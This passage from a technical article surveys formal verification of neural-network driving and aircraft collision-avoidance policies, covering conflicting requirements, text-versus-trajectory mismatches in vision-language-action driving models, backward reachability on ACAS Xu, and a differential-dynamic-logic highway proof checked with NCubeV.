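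Braking has a similar problem with traffic behind. Suppose two cars drive at 30 m/s, 10 metres apart, and the front one brakes at 5 m/s². If the rear driver reacts after one second and brakes equally hard, the cars touch 2.5 seconds after the front car started braking. Under RSS, the front car is allowed to brake because the rear driver is to blame for following too closely, but the collision still violates the requirement "no collision".

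In the controller model by Prebet and colleagues, when the chosen acceleration is not provably safe, the car brakes if the other vehicle is ahead and accelerates if that vehicle is behind. The model includes only one other vehicle. With one vehicle close ahead and another close behind, these rules would call for both braking and accelerating, and slowing gently may be better than either.

### Requirements that leave only a harmful action

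Engineers usually write requirements one at a time, and each can be sensible without the whole set being safe. Consider a highway-env policy with four rules:

| Situation | Forbidden action |
|---|---|
| A car is alongside on the left | LANE_LEFT |
| A car is alongside on the right | LANE_RIGHT |
| A car is close behind | SLOWER |
| A slower car is ahead | FASTER |

In dense traffic all four situations can occur at once. The rules then allow only IDLE, which keeps the car closing in on the slower car ahead. A verifier can prove that the policy obeys all four rules, even though obeying them here leads to a collision.

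Adding a fifth rule against IDLE leaves no permitted action where the regions of all five rules overlap. Argmax always selects an action, so no network can satisfy all the rules there. The verifier will return a counterexample to at least one of them, and retraining cannot help because the rules conflict.

An engineer can find such conflicts before running a verifier. If the rules are written as boxes, two regions overlap when their ranges overlap for every input. The engineer can then list the actions still allowed in each overlap. If there are none, the rules contradict each other. If there is only one, the rules require it, and the engineer has to decide whether it is acceptable there. In the example it is not, so one of the bans has to be relaxed. A collision from behind at a low closing speed may be preferable to a faster one ahead, in which case the ban on SLOWER should end where the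 gap ahead becomes critical.

A rule can also prevent useful driving without causing a crash. Bombarda and colleagues tested a strict braking rule with one of the supplied single-lane policies. The rule required SLOWER whenever the gap was below the safe distance for the worst case, with the ego vehicle at top speed and the car ahead stationary. With a top speed of 40 m/s and the other values from the earlier RSS example, that distance is 245 metres. The policy's view extends only 200 metres, so it would then have to brake for every car in view.

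In runs of 100 seconds at one decision per second, the average distance driven fell from 0.97 km without the strict rule to 0.08 km with it. Neither version crashed in 50 runs. The policy already slows to a halt when it sees no car ahead, and the strict rule made it stop sooner. When the researchers used the ordinary safe distance and added a rule that required FASTER at large gaps, the car covered 1.44 km, again without a crash. If a set of requirements only forbids actions or only demands braking, a car standing still on a highway counts as a success unless a rule like this one is added.

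### Models that state one manoeuvre and plan another

Newer driving systems add another step between the named action and the motion. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and produces both text, such as "slow down for the pedestrian", and a trajectory, which is a list of positions for the next few seconds. The car follows the trajectory, so a check on the stated manoeuvre applies to the car's motion only as far as the trajectory matches the text.

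*DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of planned trajectories that do not match the selected action. At a green light, a model trained on recorded driving chose "accelerate" but planned a trajectory in which the car barely moved. In another case, the model's stated action was a right turn, but its planned trajectory went almost straight and stopped early.

To measure disagreement, researchers write a rule that reads the manoeuvre off the trajectory and compare the result with the text. Zhang and colleagues look 3 seconds ahead. A trajectory that ends below 0.5 m/s counts as stop. Otherwise, a speed change of more than 1 m/s counts as slow or accelerate, and anything else counts as keep. If $d_t$ is the stated decision in frame $t$, $a_t$ the planned trajectory and $\Phi$ the rule, the "say-do gap" over $N$ frames is

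$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\Phi(a_t) \neq d_t\right],$$

the share of frames in which the two differ. The "say-exec gap" uses the path that the car actually drove instead of the planned one.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, compared directions instead of speeds. They selected scenes in which a model's text described a move to the left or right, and checked which side the planned trajectory ended on.

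| Model | What the researchers compared | Text and plan disagree | Text and driven path disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Left or right | 15 of 202 scenes (7%) | – |
| Alpamayo-R1 | Left or right | 62 of 121 scenes (51%) | – |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Left or right | 84 of 155 scenes (54%) | – |
| SimLingo | Speed | 49.3% of frames | 21.0% |
| MindDrive | Speed | 83.5% of frames | 69.6% |
| Commit2Drive | Speed | 1.8% of frames | 52.4% |

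For the two Alpamayo models, the announced direction predicted the planned one no better than chance. The measure may explain some of this, because if the announced action is a small nudge to the right on a road that bends left, the planned trajectory may include the nudge and still end on the left. But for Alpamayo-1.5, the median end points of "left" and "right" trajectories were 1 centimetre apart, compared with 7 metres for AutoVLA, so its text carried almost no information about the planned direction.

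MindDrive's 83.5% is worse than chance, since picking one of four speed decisions at random would disagree with the plan 75% of the time. This suggests a systematic difference in meaning. Zhang and colleagues had to translate MindDrive's statements into their own four classes, and a phrase like "maintain a moderate speed" fits a car still accelerating to a moderate speed. When they compared only yielding actions (stop or slow), the gap was 19.8%. The disagreement also comes partly from the training data, where the speed labels matched what the recorded driver did next in only 40% of frames.

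Wording explains only part of the mismatch. In five successive frames of one simulated drive, MindDrive's output described maintaining a slow or moderate speed, but its plan accelerated, and the car hit a pedestrian 0.4 seconds after the last of those frames. When the researchers forced the model to choose a different speed decision, the trajectory followed the new decision in 27% to 30% of frames. MindDrive's decision selects one of seven candidate trajectories, and in 86% of the frames tested, all seven amounted to the same manoeuvre. A proof about which decision scores highest would therefore reveal very little about how that car drives.

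Manalu and colleagues tested the same dependence by reversing or swapping the decision stated in the text while keeping the images the same. They measured how much further the trajectory moved than it did after a paraphrase, as a percentage of the shift caused by blank camera images. Changing the meaning moved the trajectories of AutoVLA and a model called ORION by an average of 3%, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved them by 16%. Changing the meaning had a larger effect on Alpamayo-1.5, whose trajectories moved by 14% to 19%.

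Training can make a model's plan agree more closely with its text. Zheng and colleagues scored this agreement in DriveMA at 91.3% after supervised training and 88.5% after further training that rewarded only good trajectories. Adding a reward for agreement raised the score to 98.8%, but the reward and the score use the same formula, so the model was trained directly on the measure used to test it. Zhang and colleagues trained Commit2Drive on several alternative decisions for each scene, each with its own trajectory, so that the model could not plan well without using the decision. When a decision was then forced on the model, its trajectory followed that decision in at least 99% of frames.

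Commit2Drive's last figure in the table is the most relevant to safety requirements. On a ten-route test, the model's text differed from its plan in only 1.8% of frames, but the driven path differed from the text in 52.4%. The model makes a new plan at every step, so even when the text and plan agree, a decision to slow down can be replaced by a decision to accelerate well before the 3 seconds are over.

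### What a requirement has to name besides the action

To turn the rule "select SLOWER whenever the gap to the car ahead is below the safe distance" into a requirement on the car, the engineer first replaces the action's name with its physical effect, such as a deceleration of at least 5 m/s² until the car stops. For the ABZ policies, the engineer must then add the old target speed to the description of the situation, alongside the network's inputs, and check the controller's formula for every value that this target can take. The check fails immediately, because it can be 5 m/s or more above the current speed.

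The car must maintain the deceleration until the next decision, and the safe-distance calculation must use the time between decisions as the response time. If the car may be in the middle of a lane change, the requirement must also cover the rest of that manoeuvre.

Finally, the engineer states the assumptions about other drivers. The rule could then read: "When the gap is below the safe distance for a 1-second response time, the car brakes at 5 m/s² or more for the next second, provided that the car ahead brakes at no more than 5 m/s² and the car behind keeps its own safe distance." In addition to the score comparison, the engineer needs evidence from the controller's code and brake tests to support the deceleration, and from traffic data or regulations to support the limits on other drivers.

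## Proofs that follow a whole sequence of decisions

A car can crash even if its policy obeys a well-worded braking rule at every decision and the brakes work as assumed. A proof about one decision does not limit what situation the car will be in at the next one. A closed-loop check covers the whole sequence of decisions by calculating how the policy, the car and the traffic affect each other over time.

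### What a closed-loop check needs

Besides the policy $\pi$, the engineer has to supply a set $X_0$ of states in which a drive can start, a set $B$ of bad states such as collisions, and a model of motion $f$. The model gives the state at the next decision from the present state and the selected action:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi(s_t)).$$

The system is safe if no sequence that starts in $X_0$ reaches $B$. A counterexample is therefore a whole drive from a permitted start to a collision.

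The state has to include everything that affects the motion, even quantities the network never receives, such as the old target speed in the ABZ policies. If other drivers can choose what to do, $f$ gives a set of possible next states, and the proof has to cover all of them.

A closed-loop check also avoids some false alarms. A single-decision check fails if the policy selects a forbidden action anywhere in the region, even in situations the policy never gets the car into.

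### Why good decisions can add up to a crash

A hypothetical car approaches a stationary vehicle at 20 m/s, its top speed, and makes one decision per second. The action SLOWER immediately cuts the speed by 10 m/s, and IDLE keeps the speed unchanged. The policy selects SLOWER at every gap of 20 metres or less and IDLE at every larger gap, so it never breaks the rule "brake within 20 metres".

| Starting gap | Gap after each second | Result |
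|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 20 m, 10 m, 10 m | Stops 10 m short |
| 50 m | 30 m, 10 m, 0 m | Hits the vehicle at 10 m/s |

The car that starts further away crashes because it decides at 50, 30 and 10 metres and so starts braking too late. Raising the threshold to 30 metres would fix this.

Other failures can occur at any threshold. Suppose a rule forbids IDLE and FASTER when a stationary vehicle is ahead. A policy that alternates between LANE_LEFT and LANE_RIGHT obeys the rule at every decision, but each action cancels the one before, so the car can still hit the vehicle. The same weakness affects the ACAS Xu requirement that the network advise some turn when an intruder is straight ahead. A network that advised turning 1.5 degrees left and 1.5 degrees right in alternate seconds would satisfy the requirement, but the aircraft would barely change course.

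Small errors can also build up. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust to small disturbances at every step and still become unsafe after many steps.

### Working backwards from a collision

One way to look for such sequences is to start from the collision and work out how the car could have got there. In the example, the car hits the vehicle when the gap reaches 0 metres at 10 m/s. Two states could have led there one second earlier:

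| Time before the crash | Gap and speed | Action that leads towards the crash | Does the policy select it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 10 m, 10 m/s | IDLE | No, so discard this state |
| 1 s | 10 m, 20 m/s | SLOWER | Yes |
| 2 s | 30 m, 20 m/s | IDLE | Yes |
| 3 s | 50 m, 20 m/s | IDLE | Yes |

If a drive can start at 50 metres and 20 m/s, the search has found a counterexample. If every chain of predecessors ended in a discarded state before reaching a permitted starting state, the policy would be safe.

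Bak and Tran applied this method, called backward reachability, to the ACAS Xu networks, which steer aircraft rather than cars but also choose among five actions.

### The aircraft model

The system selects an advisory once a second. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3 degrees per second, while "clear of conflict" leaves it unchanged. The system runs one of 45 networks, depending on the previous advisory and how soon the two aircraft will be at the same altitude. A collision here means the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet (152 metres) apart. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, outside the system's operating range.

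Bak and Tran assumed ideal conditions, in which the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the ego aircraft also keeps its speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately. A proof under these assumptions does not cover manoeuvring intruders or delayed responses, but a collision found under them is harder to dismiss because it happens even with perfect information.

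The model also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft that approach head-on at 1,200 ft/s each close 2,400 feet between checks, so they could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone undetected. Bak and Tran note that the analysis could be extended to continuous time by enlarging the sets of states.

### Rounding the states

Positions and speeds can take infinitely many values, so the researchers added a step that rounds them to a grid before the networks run. In the first attempt, the grid had steps of 500 feet for position, 100 ft/s for speed and 1.5 degrees for heading. Every state in a grid cell then produces the same advisory, so running the network once gives the advisory for the whole cell. This works for a network of any size or type, because the method only has to run it. The aircraft's motion is not rounded.

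The collision region is much smaller than the operating range, which is one reason to search backwards. The researchers divided it into

$$4 \times 11 \times 12 \times 240 \times 5 \times 2 = 1{,}267{,}200$$

pieces, for position, ego speed, intruder speed, heading, last advisory, and whether the aircraft fly level or approach each other's altitude. For each piece, the search proceeds as follows:

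1. Calculate exactly where both aircraft were one second earlier, given the last advisory.
2. Run the networks on every grid cell that these earlier states touch, and keep the cells in which a network selects that advisory.
3. Repeat from the kept cells until none remain or one lies beyond 60,760 feet.

If no cells remain for any piece, the rounded system is safe. If the search reaches a permitted start, the researchers replay that encounter with the original networks, without rounding. If the replay ends safely, they halve the grid steps and search again.

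A proof obtained this way applies only to the rounded system, so an operator would have to install the rounding step in the aircraft to benefit from it. Bak and Tran suggest that rounding could suit certification because a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table, though it performs slightly worse.

### Collisions in the original networks

The search usually found a counterexample in less than a minute, and the original networks collided in the replay too. Narrower searches then produced further cases. Four of them show different faults:

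| Ego speed | Intruder speed | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the ego aircraft is too slow to get clear |
| 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | The system turns the ego aircraft back into the intruder's path |
| 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | The aircraft start at different altitudes, and the system keeps advising right turns until they collide |
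| 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | The advice switches from weak left to strong right late in a 159-second encounter |

In the second case, the intruder comes from behind and the ego aircraft is already moving away from its path. When they are 54,540 feet apart, the system advises a weak right turn. It continues to advise right turns for 54 seconds, until the aircraft are 254 feet apart. The published positions and speeds imply that, without any turn, they would have passed about 4,250 feet (1.3 km) apart. Developers often judge such systems by how much they reduce collisions over many simulations, and a system can do well on that measure while causing collisions like this one.

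A jump in one of the network's inputs probably caused the last case. The network receives the intruder's direction as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees, so the number flips from one end of the range to the other when the intruder crosses the line directly behind the aircraft. The advice reversed at exactly that moment. A driving policy that receives angles in this form could have the same problem.

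### A proof for fast aircraft

Many of the collisions involved a slow ego aircraft, so the researchers next restricted its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s and used a finer grid of 250 feet and 50 ft/s. This time they proved the rounded system safe, covering 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The result has limited practical value because 1,000 ft/s is about 90% of the speed of sound at sea level. For speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, the proof failed and the search led to the collision at 964 ft/s.

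Bak and Tran also ran random simulations, in 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each for level flight and for changing altitude:

| | Level flight | Changing altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of unsafe paths per 1.5 million runs | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ego aircraft in any unsafe simulation | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest ego aircraft in a collision found by backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

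A single batch of runs with changing altitude would most likely have shown no collisions. Even all 150 million runs together would have suggested that aircraft faster than 343 ft/s were safe in that situation.

### Backward search for cars

The search was manageable because the rounded state has only five quantities: the relative position in two directions, the ego heading and the two speeds. Following one car in a single lane is a problem of similar size. If the gap is rounded to whole metres up to 200, and both speeds to whole m/s up to 40, there are 200 × 40 × 40 = 320,000 cells. A policy with 27 inputs, like Ford's, would have $10^{27}$ cells even if each input were rounded to just ten values.

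Other drivers also make the problem harder. The intruder in Bak and Tran's model never manoeuvres, so each state and advisory has only one possible predecessor. If a car ahead can brake or accelerate at any time, each state has many predecessors, and the search has to follow all of them.

### Predicate abstraction

Instead of using a grid, an engineer can group states by a few true-or-false statements, called predicates. In the braking example, "gap above 20 metres" and "speed above 10 m/s" divide all states into four groups. A solver then draws an arrow from one group to another if the policy's chosen action takes at least one state in the first group into the second. To test this, the solver needs the equations of motion and the usual score comparisons.

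Every real drive follows these arrows. If no chain of arrows leads from a starting state to a collision, the policy is safe.

A chain that reaches a collision may not correspond to any real drive. The safe 40-metre start is in the same group as the 30-metre state, which leads to a crash. To separate them, the engineer has to add predicates such as "gap above 30 metres", and each new one can double the number of groups.

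*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) tested this method on small networks that select the top-scoring action. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each, and the tasks were planning puzzles and Racetrack, in which a car must cross a grid without hitting the walls. Each run had a 12-hour limit.

In Racetrack, the task closest to driving, the method proved nothing until the predicates distinguished every state. Listing all the states the policy could reach took less than a second. The method did better on puzzles with too many states to list. It proved that policies for stacking six or eight blocks were safe from every starting state. In a sliding-tile puzzle, it proved the policy safe for 4,839 of 4,900 groups of starting states.

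The researchers also tried bounded model checking, which links copies of the network, one for each decision, and gives the chain to a solver. In Racetrack, the method found an unsafe path of three decisions in 37 seconds for the smallest network. For the six-block puzzle, it got no further than four to six decisions before time ran out.

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) criticises predicate abstraction for requiring access to the network's weights, a formal model of the task, and predicates supplied by hand. The state variables must also be whole numbers within fixed limits. Manganaris and colleagues consider it usually unrealistic to assume that such a discrete model describes the environment faithfully.

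In the definition by Vinzent and colleagues, a run ends if the policy selects an unavailable action, so the proof covers nothing after that point. In highway-env, the car continues with IDLE when this happens, so a model of highway-env has to include what happens next.

### Replacing the network with a table

In *Efficient LTL Model Checking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems using Policy Extraction*, Jin, Wang and Zhang (2022) build a table of actions by sampling the network instead of analysing it. They divide the state space into equal boxes and run the network on five random states in each. If at least four of the five runs select the same action, they assign that action to the box. Otherwise they draw new samples.

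The software calculates the range of states the car can reach from each box in one step and adds every box that this range touches. A standard model checker then tests requirements written in temporal logic, such as "always avoid a collision" or "eventually reach the exit".

The proof covers the table, not the network it came from. If the network selects LANE_LEFT in a tenth of a box, the sampling will usually assign another action to the whole box, and the proof will not cover those lane changes. The safe course is to install the table in the car instead of the network. In tests on four control tasks, the tables earned about as much reward as the original networks.

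The largest complete check with discrete actions was on Mountain Car, where a car has to get up a hill. It used 1.2 million boxes and took about 45 minutes. Network size made almost no difference to the running time, which was 2,567 seconds with 16 neurons per layer and 2,574 seconds with 200. However, the proof covered only one starting box, 0.0001 wide, on a track where the goal was one unit away.

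Jin and colleagues also proved that four cars in a platoon do not collide. This proof also starts from one small box, and it used 9,721 boxes and took 154 seconds. The platoon policy outputs continuous actions, so each box gets the average of the five sampled outputs. In a fourth task, where a controller steadies a moving cart, the software reached its limit of a million boxes after 24 time steps.

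### When actions can fail

All these proofs assume that the car carries out the selected action. If it sometimes doesn't, the engineer can calculate the probability of a crash within $k$ decisions. This probability is 1 in a collision state and 0 in any other state when no decisions are left. Otherwise it is

$$p_k(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s, s')\, p_{k-1}(s'),$$

where $P(s,s')$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$.

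Suppose that in the braking example, SLOWER fails 10% of the time and leaves the car's speed unchanged. Starting from 40 metres, the car must brake successfully at both 20 and 10 metres to avoid a crash. The crash probability is $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$, compared with zero if the brakes always work.

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) computes upper bounds on this probability for whole regions of starting states. Its method, MOSAIC, splits each region into boxes in which the policy always selects the same action, follows the boxes forward in time, and assumes the worst case whenever the states in a box could lead to different outcomes. If one box contained both the 30-metre and the 40-metre start, the bound for both would be 100%, because the car always crashes from 30 metres. Splitting the box between them would lower the bound for 40 metres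 to 19%.

The engineer must also specify what a failed action does. In the paper's simplest example, a failed action leaves the whole state unchanged for one step. This would freeze a moving car in place, so a driving model needs a rule like the one above, in which the car keeps moving.

The only fault tested in the experiments is an action being carried out twice by mistake, with a probability of 20%. The two tasks were balancing a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, using networks with three layers of 64 neurons. MOSAIC analysed sequences of up to seven decisions, which took up to 225,000 abstract states and about 50 minutes for the pendulum. For large parts of the pole-balancing task, the bound was close to zero.

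*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) describes a method that checks one policy on a finite probabilistic model of the task, instead of encoding the network as constraints. The method requires this model as an input.

### Closed-loop results for cars

Among driving tasks, these methods have worked best on cruise control with two actions. The car ahead holds 28 m/s, and at each step the policy either speeds up or slows down. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied policies that sample their actions on this task, again over seven decisions. The upper bound on the crash probability depended heavily on the shapes used to group states. It was 62% with coarse rectangles, which took 29 minutes to compute, and 3.1% with octagons and finer splitting, which took 152 minutes. A high bound may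 therefore result from coarse grouping rather than an unsafe policy.

*Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) proves safety over an unlimited number of decisions for policies that take the top-scoring action. The software stops when a step adds no states beyond those already covered. Because the positions of two cars on a road never repeat, enclosing the states in rectangles or octagons failed, and the researchers had to design a shape that tracks the gap between the cars. With it they proved 20 of 22 networks safe, each within 300 seconds.

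When the measured gap and speed could each be off by up to 0.05, they proved only 5 of the 22. The other 17 may still be safe, because the method can run out of time or end without an answer.

The paper's description of the task does not quite fit this result. It gives a braking rate of 1 m/s² and allows the car to start 30 metres behind the car ahead and 8 m/s faster. Braking at that rate, the car would gain 32 metres on the one ahead before their speeds matched, so the experiment must have used stronger brakes or different starting conditions.

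The same study also tested a shortcut that combines single-decision results with a model of motion. It computed, from the network alone, the range of observations in which the network could select each action, and then let the car take any action whose range included its current state. This failed on every task. Separate ranges for gap and speed ignore how the two are related, so the model allows actions that the network would never select.

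Proofs over longer sequences of decisions in denser traffic remain difficult. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares more than a dozen methods for verifying learned policies, and only three cover more than one decision. The survey attributes this to how demanding it is to model motion and uncertainty over many steps.

In their 2025 work on the ABZ case study, Prebet and colleagues derived a condition on each action that also keeps the next decision safe. This let them prove, without tracing states step by step, that a car in a single lane avoids collisions however long the trip lasts.

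## A highway proof that gives each action its own safe distance

For each action, Prebet and colleagues derived a minimum distance to the car ahead. In a single lane, the ego vehicle needs the shortest distance to brake safely, a longer one to keep its speed, and the longest to accelerate. They proved that a car that keeps to these minimums can still stop in time at its next decision, and therefore at every later one. A verifier then only has to check, one decision at a time, that the network never selects an action when the distance is too short for it.

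That last step checks a single decision, but it supports a guarantee for the whole trip because the distances come from a proof about how the cars move.

### A model of two cars

The proof uses differential dynamic logic (dL), a language for systems in which software makes decisions at certain moments and quantities such as speed change continuously in between. If the program α describes such a system, the formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every possible run of α. Verifying such systems is undecidable in general, as Platzer notes in *Hybrid dynamical systems logic and its refinements* (2025), so no program can settle every case by itself. People therefore guide the proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that checks each step.

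Prebet and colleagues introduce the method with a simplified car whose controller sets the velocity $v$ directly, at least once every $T$ seconds. The car must keep its position $p$ above zero. A velocity is safe if $p + Tv > 0$, so with $p = 10$ metres and $T = 1$ second, the controller may choose −9 m/s but not −11 m/s. Researchers call such a rule a control envelope. It defines the permitted choices without specifying which one the controller must make, so one proof covers every controller that stays within it.

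The proof is by induction. The condition $p > 0$ is true at the start, and any cycle that begins with it true also ends with it true, so it holds after any number of cycles. This makes it an invariant.

The highway model has two cars in one lane and repeats these steps without limit:

- The other car chooses any acceleration from its hardest braking to its full acceleration, and can change it at any time.
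- The ego vehicle chooses an acceleration at least once every $T$ seconds, at intervals that may vary.
- Both cars move continuously, at speeds between zero and a common top speed.

The ego vehicle's brakes deliver between $b_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$. The two cars collide when their centres are less than one car length $L$ apart.

The researchers proved that the ego vehicle never collides with the other car if it starts far enough away. KeYmaera X checked all eight parts of the work in about three minutes. The proof treats the constants as symbols, so an engineer can change the cycle time or a braking rate without redoing the proof.

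### How the distances arise

While a car brakes at a constant rate, the point where it will stop stays fixed. The whole calculation rests on this fact.

Take an ego vehicle at 25 m/s and a front car at 20 m/s, with braking and acceleration of 5 m/s², one decision per second and cars 5 metres long. The ego vehicle needs 25² / 10 = 62.5 metres to stop, and the front car needs 20² / 10 = 40 metres. If both brake now, the ego vehicle covers 22.5 metres more, so their centres must be more than 22.5 + 5 = 27.5 metres apart. In general, with $x_r$ and $v_r$ for the ego vehicle at the rear and $x_f$ and $v_f$ for the front car, the cars must not already overlap and

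$$x_f - x_r > \frac{v_r^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}} + L.$$

Braking preserves this invariant because neither stopping point moves. If the front car brakes more gently than assumed, its stopping point moves forward, which adds room.

The other two actions move the ego vehicle's own stopping point forward, so they need extra distance to begin with:

| Action | How far the stopping point moves in 1 s | Distance between centres must exceed |
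|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0 m | 27.5 m |
| Idle | 25 m | 27.5 + 25 = 52.5 m |
| Accelerate | 55 m | 27.5 + 55 = 82.5 m |

Accelerating moves the stopping point by 55 metres for two reasons. The car travels 27.5 metres during the second, and its speed rises to 30 m/s, from which it needs 90 metres to stop instead of 62.5. With acceleration $a$, the general formula for the extra distance is

$$\left(1 + \frac{a}{b_{\min}}\right)\left(v_r T + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,T^2\right).$$

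The 82.5 metres is the RSS distance of 77.5 metres plus one car length, added because RSS measures from bumper to bumper while this model measures between centres. RSS assumes that the rear car accelerates fully throughout its response time and then brakes, which is what happens when the car selects accelerate for one cycle and brakes at the next decision.

A policy that had to brake whenever the gap was below the RSS distance could not idle at gaps between 52.5 and 82.5 metres, although idling there is safe. In ordinary traffic, with both cars driving at 25 m/s, the ego vehicle may idle at any distance above 30 metres, while the RSS rule would require a gap of 60 metres.

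To see what the idle distance achieves, suppose the ego vehicle idles for one second while the front car brakes fully. The front car slows to 15 m/s and covers 17.5 metres, so the gap shrinks by 7.5 metres. At the new speeds, the distance needed to brake is 62.5 − 22.5 + 5 = 45 metres.

| Distance before idling | Distance after 1 s | Needed to brake | Distance between centres when both have stopped |
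|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 52.5 m | 45 m | 12.5 m |
| 50 m | 42.5 m | 45 m | 2.5 m, so the cars collide |

Prebet and colleagues also proved the case in which the other car is behind. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates to top speed and never brakes, so the ego vehicle must be able to reach top speed before the rear car catches up. If the top speed is 40 m/s, the ego vehicle is moving at 20 m/s and the rear car is moving at 25 m/s, their centres must be more than 22.5 metres apart. The check on the network covers only the case in which the ego vehicle is behind.

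### From distances to scores

The proved model chooses an acceleration, whereas the network outputs three scores. To connect them, the researchers wrote a second controller that receives three arbitrary numbers, applies argmax, sets the corresponding acceleration and then applies the same safety test. They proved that this controller refines the first one, which means that the first could also do anything the second does. The guarantee against collisions therefore also applies to the second controller.

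A method called ModelPlex then turns the controller into a formula about the values before and after a decision. For the toy car, the formula requires that the new velocity satisfy $p + Tv > 0$ and that the decision leave the position unchanged. For the highway network, after simplification, it requires one of three things:

- Brake has the highest score.
- Idle has the highest score, and the distance exceeds the one for idling.
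- Accelerate has the highest score, and the distance exceeds the one for accelerating.

Braking has no distance of its own in this formula because the invariant already guarantees it. In the example, the requirement on the scores changes with the distance between centres:

| Distance between centres | Actions that pass | What the scores must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 27.5 m | None | No requirement, because the situation is outside the invariant |
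| 27.5 to 52.5 m | Brake | Brake scores at least as high as idle and accelerate |
| 52.5 to 82.5 m | Brake, idle | Accelerate does not have the highest score |
| Above 82.5 m | All three | No requirement |

At 40 metres, for instance, only braking passes.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) shows how to get from this formula to a guarantee about a real network. Its method, VerSAILLE, uses a verifier to search for an input inside the invariant at which the network's scores violate the formula. If no such input exists, the network keeps the modelled car safe for a trip of any length. The proof represents the network as a program in dL and shows that this program refines the control envelope.

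Like other single-decision checks, this one can fail because of situations that the policy never gets the car into. Engineers can, however, restrict the check to the range of values they trained the network on.

The formula is also stricter than necessary at top speed. A car at that speed cannot go any faster, so accelerate has the same effect as idle. The formula still requires the longer distance for accelerate, so a network that selects it at top speed can fail the check without putting the car at risk.

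### Checking curved regions with NCubeV

The distances contain squared speeds, so the regions have curved boundaries, and most verifiers accept only straight ones. NCubeV, which Teuber and colleagues built for such conditions, works in four steps:

1. It encloses each curve between straight line segments.
2. It splits the question into linear queries and passes them to an ordinary verifier, nnenum.
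3. When nnenum finds a counterexample, NCubeV takes the whole surrounding region in which the same neurons are active. The network is a plain weighted sum there.
4. A solver that handles the original curves exactly checks whether the region contains a real violation. If the violation came only from the straight segments, NCubeV discards the region.

Repeating this produces a complete list of the regions that contain counterexamples. An engineer can use the list to retrain the network or to decide where other software should take over.

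The method can also prove a network safe. Teuber and colleagues checked eight networks that advise aircraft to climb or descend, for encounters with an intruder in level flight. They proved two of them safe in about 20 minutes each, leaving out the advisory "clear of conflict". The other six each had between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions. For one of the two safe networks, the straight segments alone produced false counterexamples, so the proof needed the exact check in step 4.

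### The first highway network

The theorem does not apply to the policies supplied for the case study, whose brake action can speed the car up, so Prebet and colleagues trained their own network. It has two layers of 256 neurons, and its actions set the acceleration directly. They report in their slides that it had no crashes in 1,000 simulated runs in highway-env's default traffic.

NCubeV then searched all situations inside the invariant with one car ahead and found 14,917 counterexample regions in 3.6 hours. The researchers started simulated drives from inputs that represent these regions, which led to 538 crashes in default traffic and 3,593 when the front car made an emergency stop. The ego vehicle could have avoided all 538 crashes in default traffic by braking.

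Many counterexamples did not lead to a crash because whether the cars collide after one depends on what the front car does next. In the earlier example, idling at 50 metres breaks the requirement, but the cars collide only if the front car brakes hard.

The number of regions is not a violation rate either, because the regions are pieces of the input space that differ in size. A network with more neurons can also divide the same unsafe area into more regions. Finding the share of situations in which the network fails would require adding up the regions' volumes.

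The 1,000 runs missed these failures partly because the simulated traffic is mild. Highway-env controls the other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, which researchers designed to study congestion, and cars that follow it rarely brake hard. The simulator also seems to start its drives from a small share of the situations that the specification allows. The network trained in this same traffic, so emergency stops were missing from both its training and the test.

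The problem became obvious when the researchers ran a different test, with 1,000 drives in which the front car made an emergency stop and the ego vehicle's brakes delivered only the guaranteed minimum. The ego vehicle crashed in 996 of these drives, even though they all started inside the invariant, where the right decisions would have prevented every crash.

### The retrained network

For the second network, the researchers changed the training. They placed 80% of the starting situations inside the invariant, and at each decision step a car had a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop. They also fixed the braking rate at 5 m/s². The network had only two layers of 16 neurons, because the computation needed to list all counterexamples can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

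The new network had no crashes in 1,000 runs with a braking front car. The verifier still found thousands of failures:

| | First network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2 × 256 | 2 × 16 |
| Crashes in 1,000 runs with a braking front car | 996 | 0 |
| Cars in the situations checked | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
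| Crashes from these regions, default traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes from these regions, braking front car | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The higher crash counts do not show that retraining made the network worse, because the second check included up to three additional cars ahead and the drives started from different counterexamples. The second network did far better on the 1,000 runs, which are a fairer comparison.

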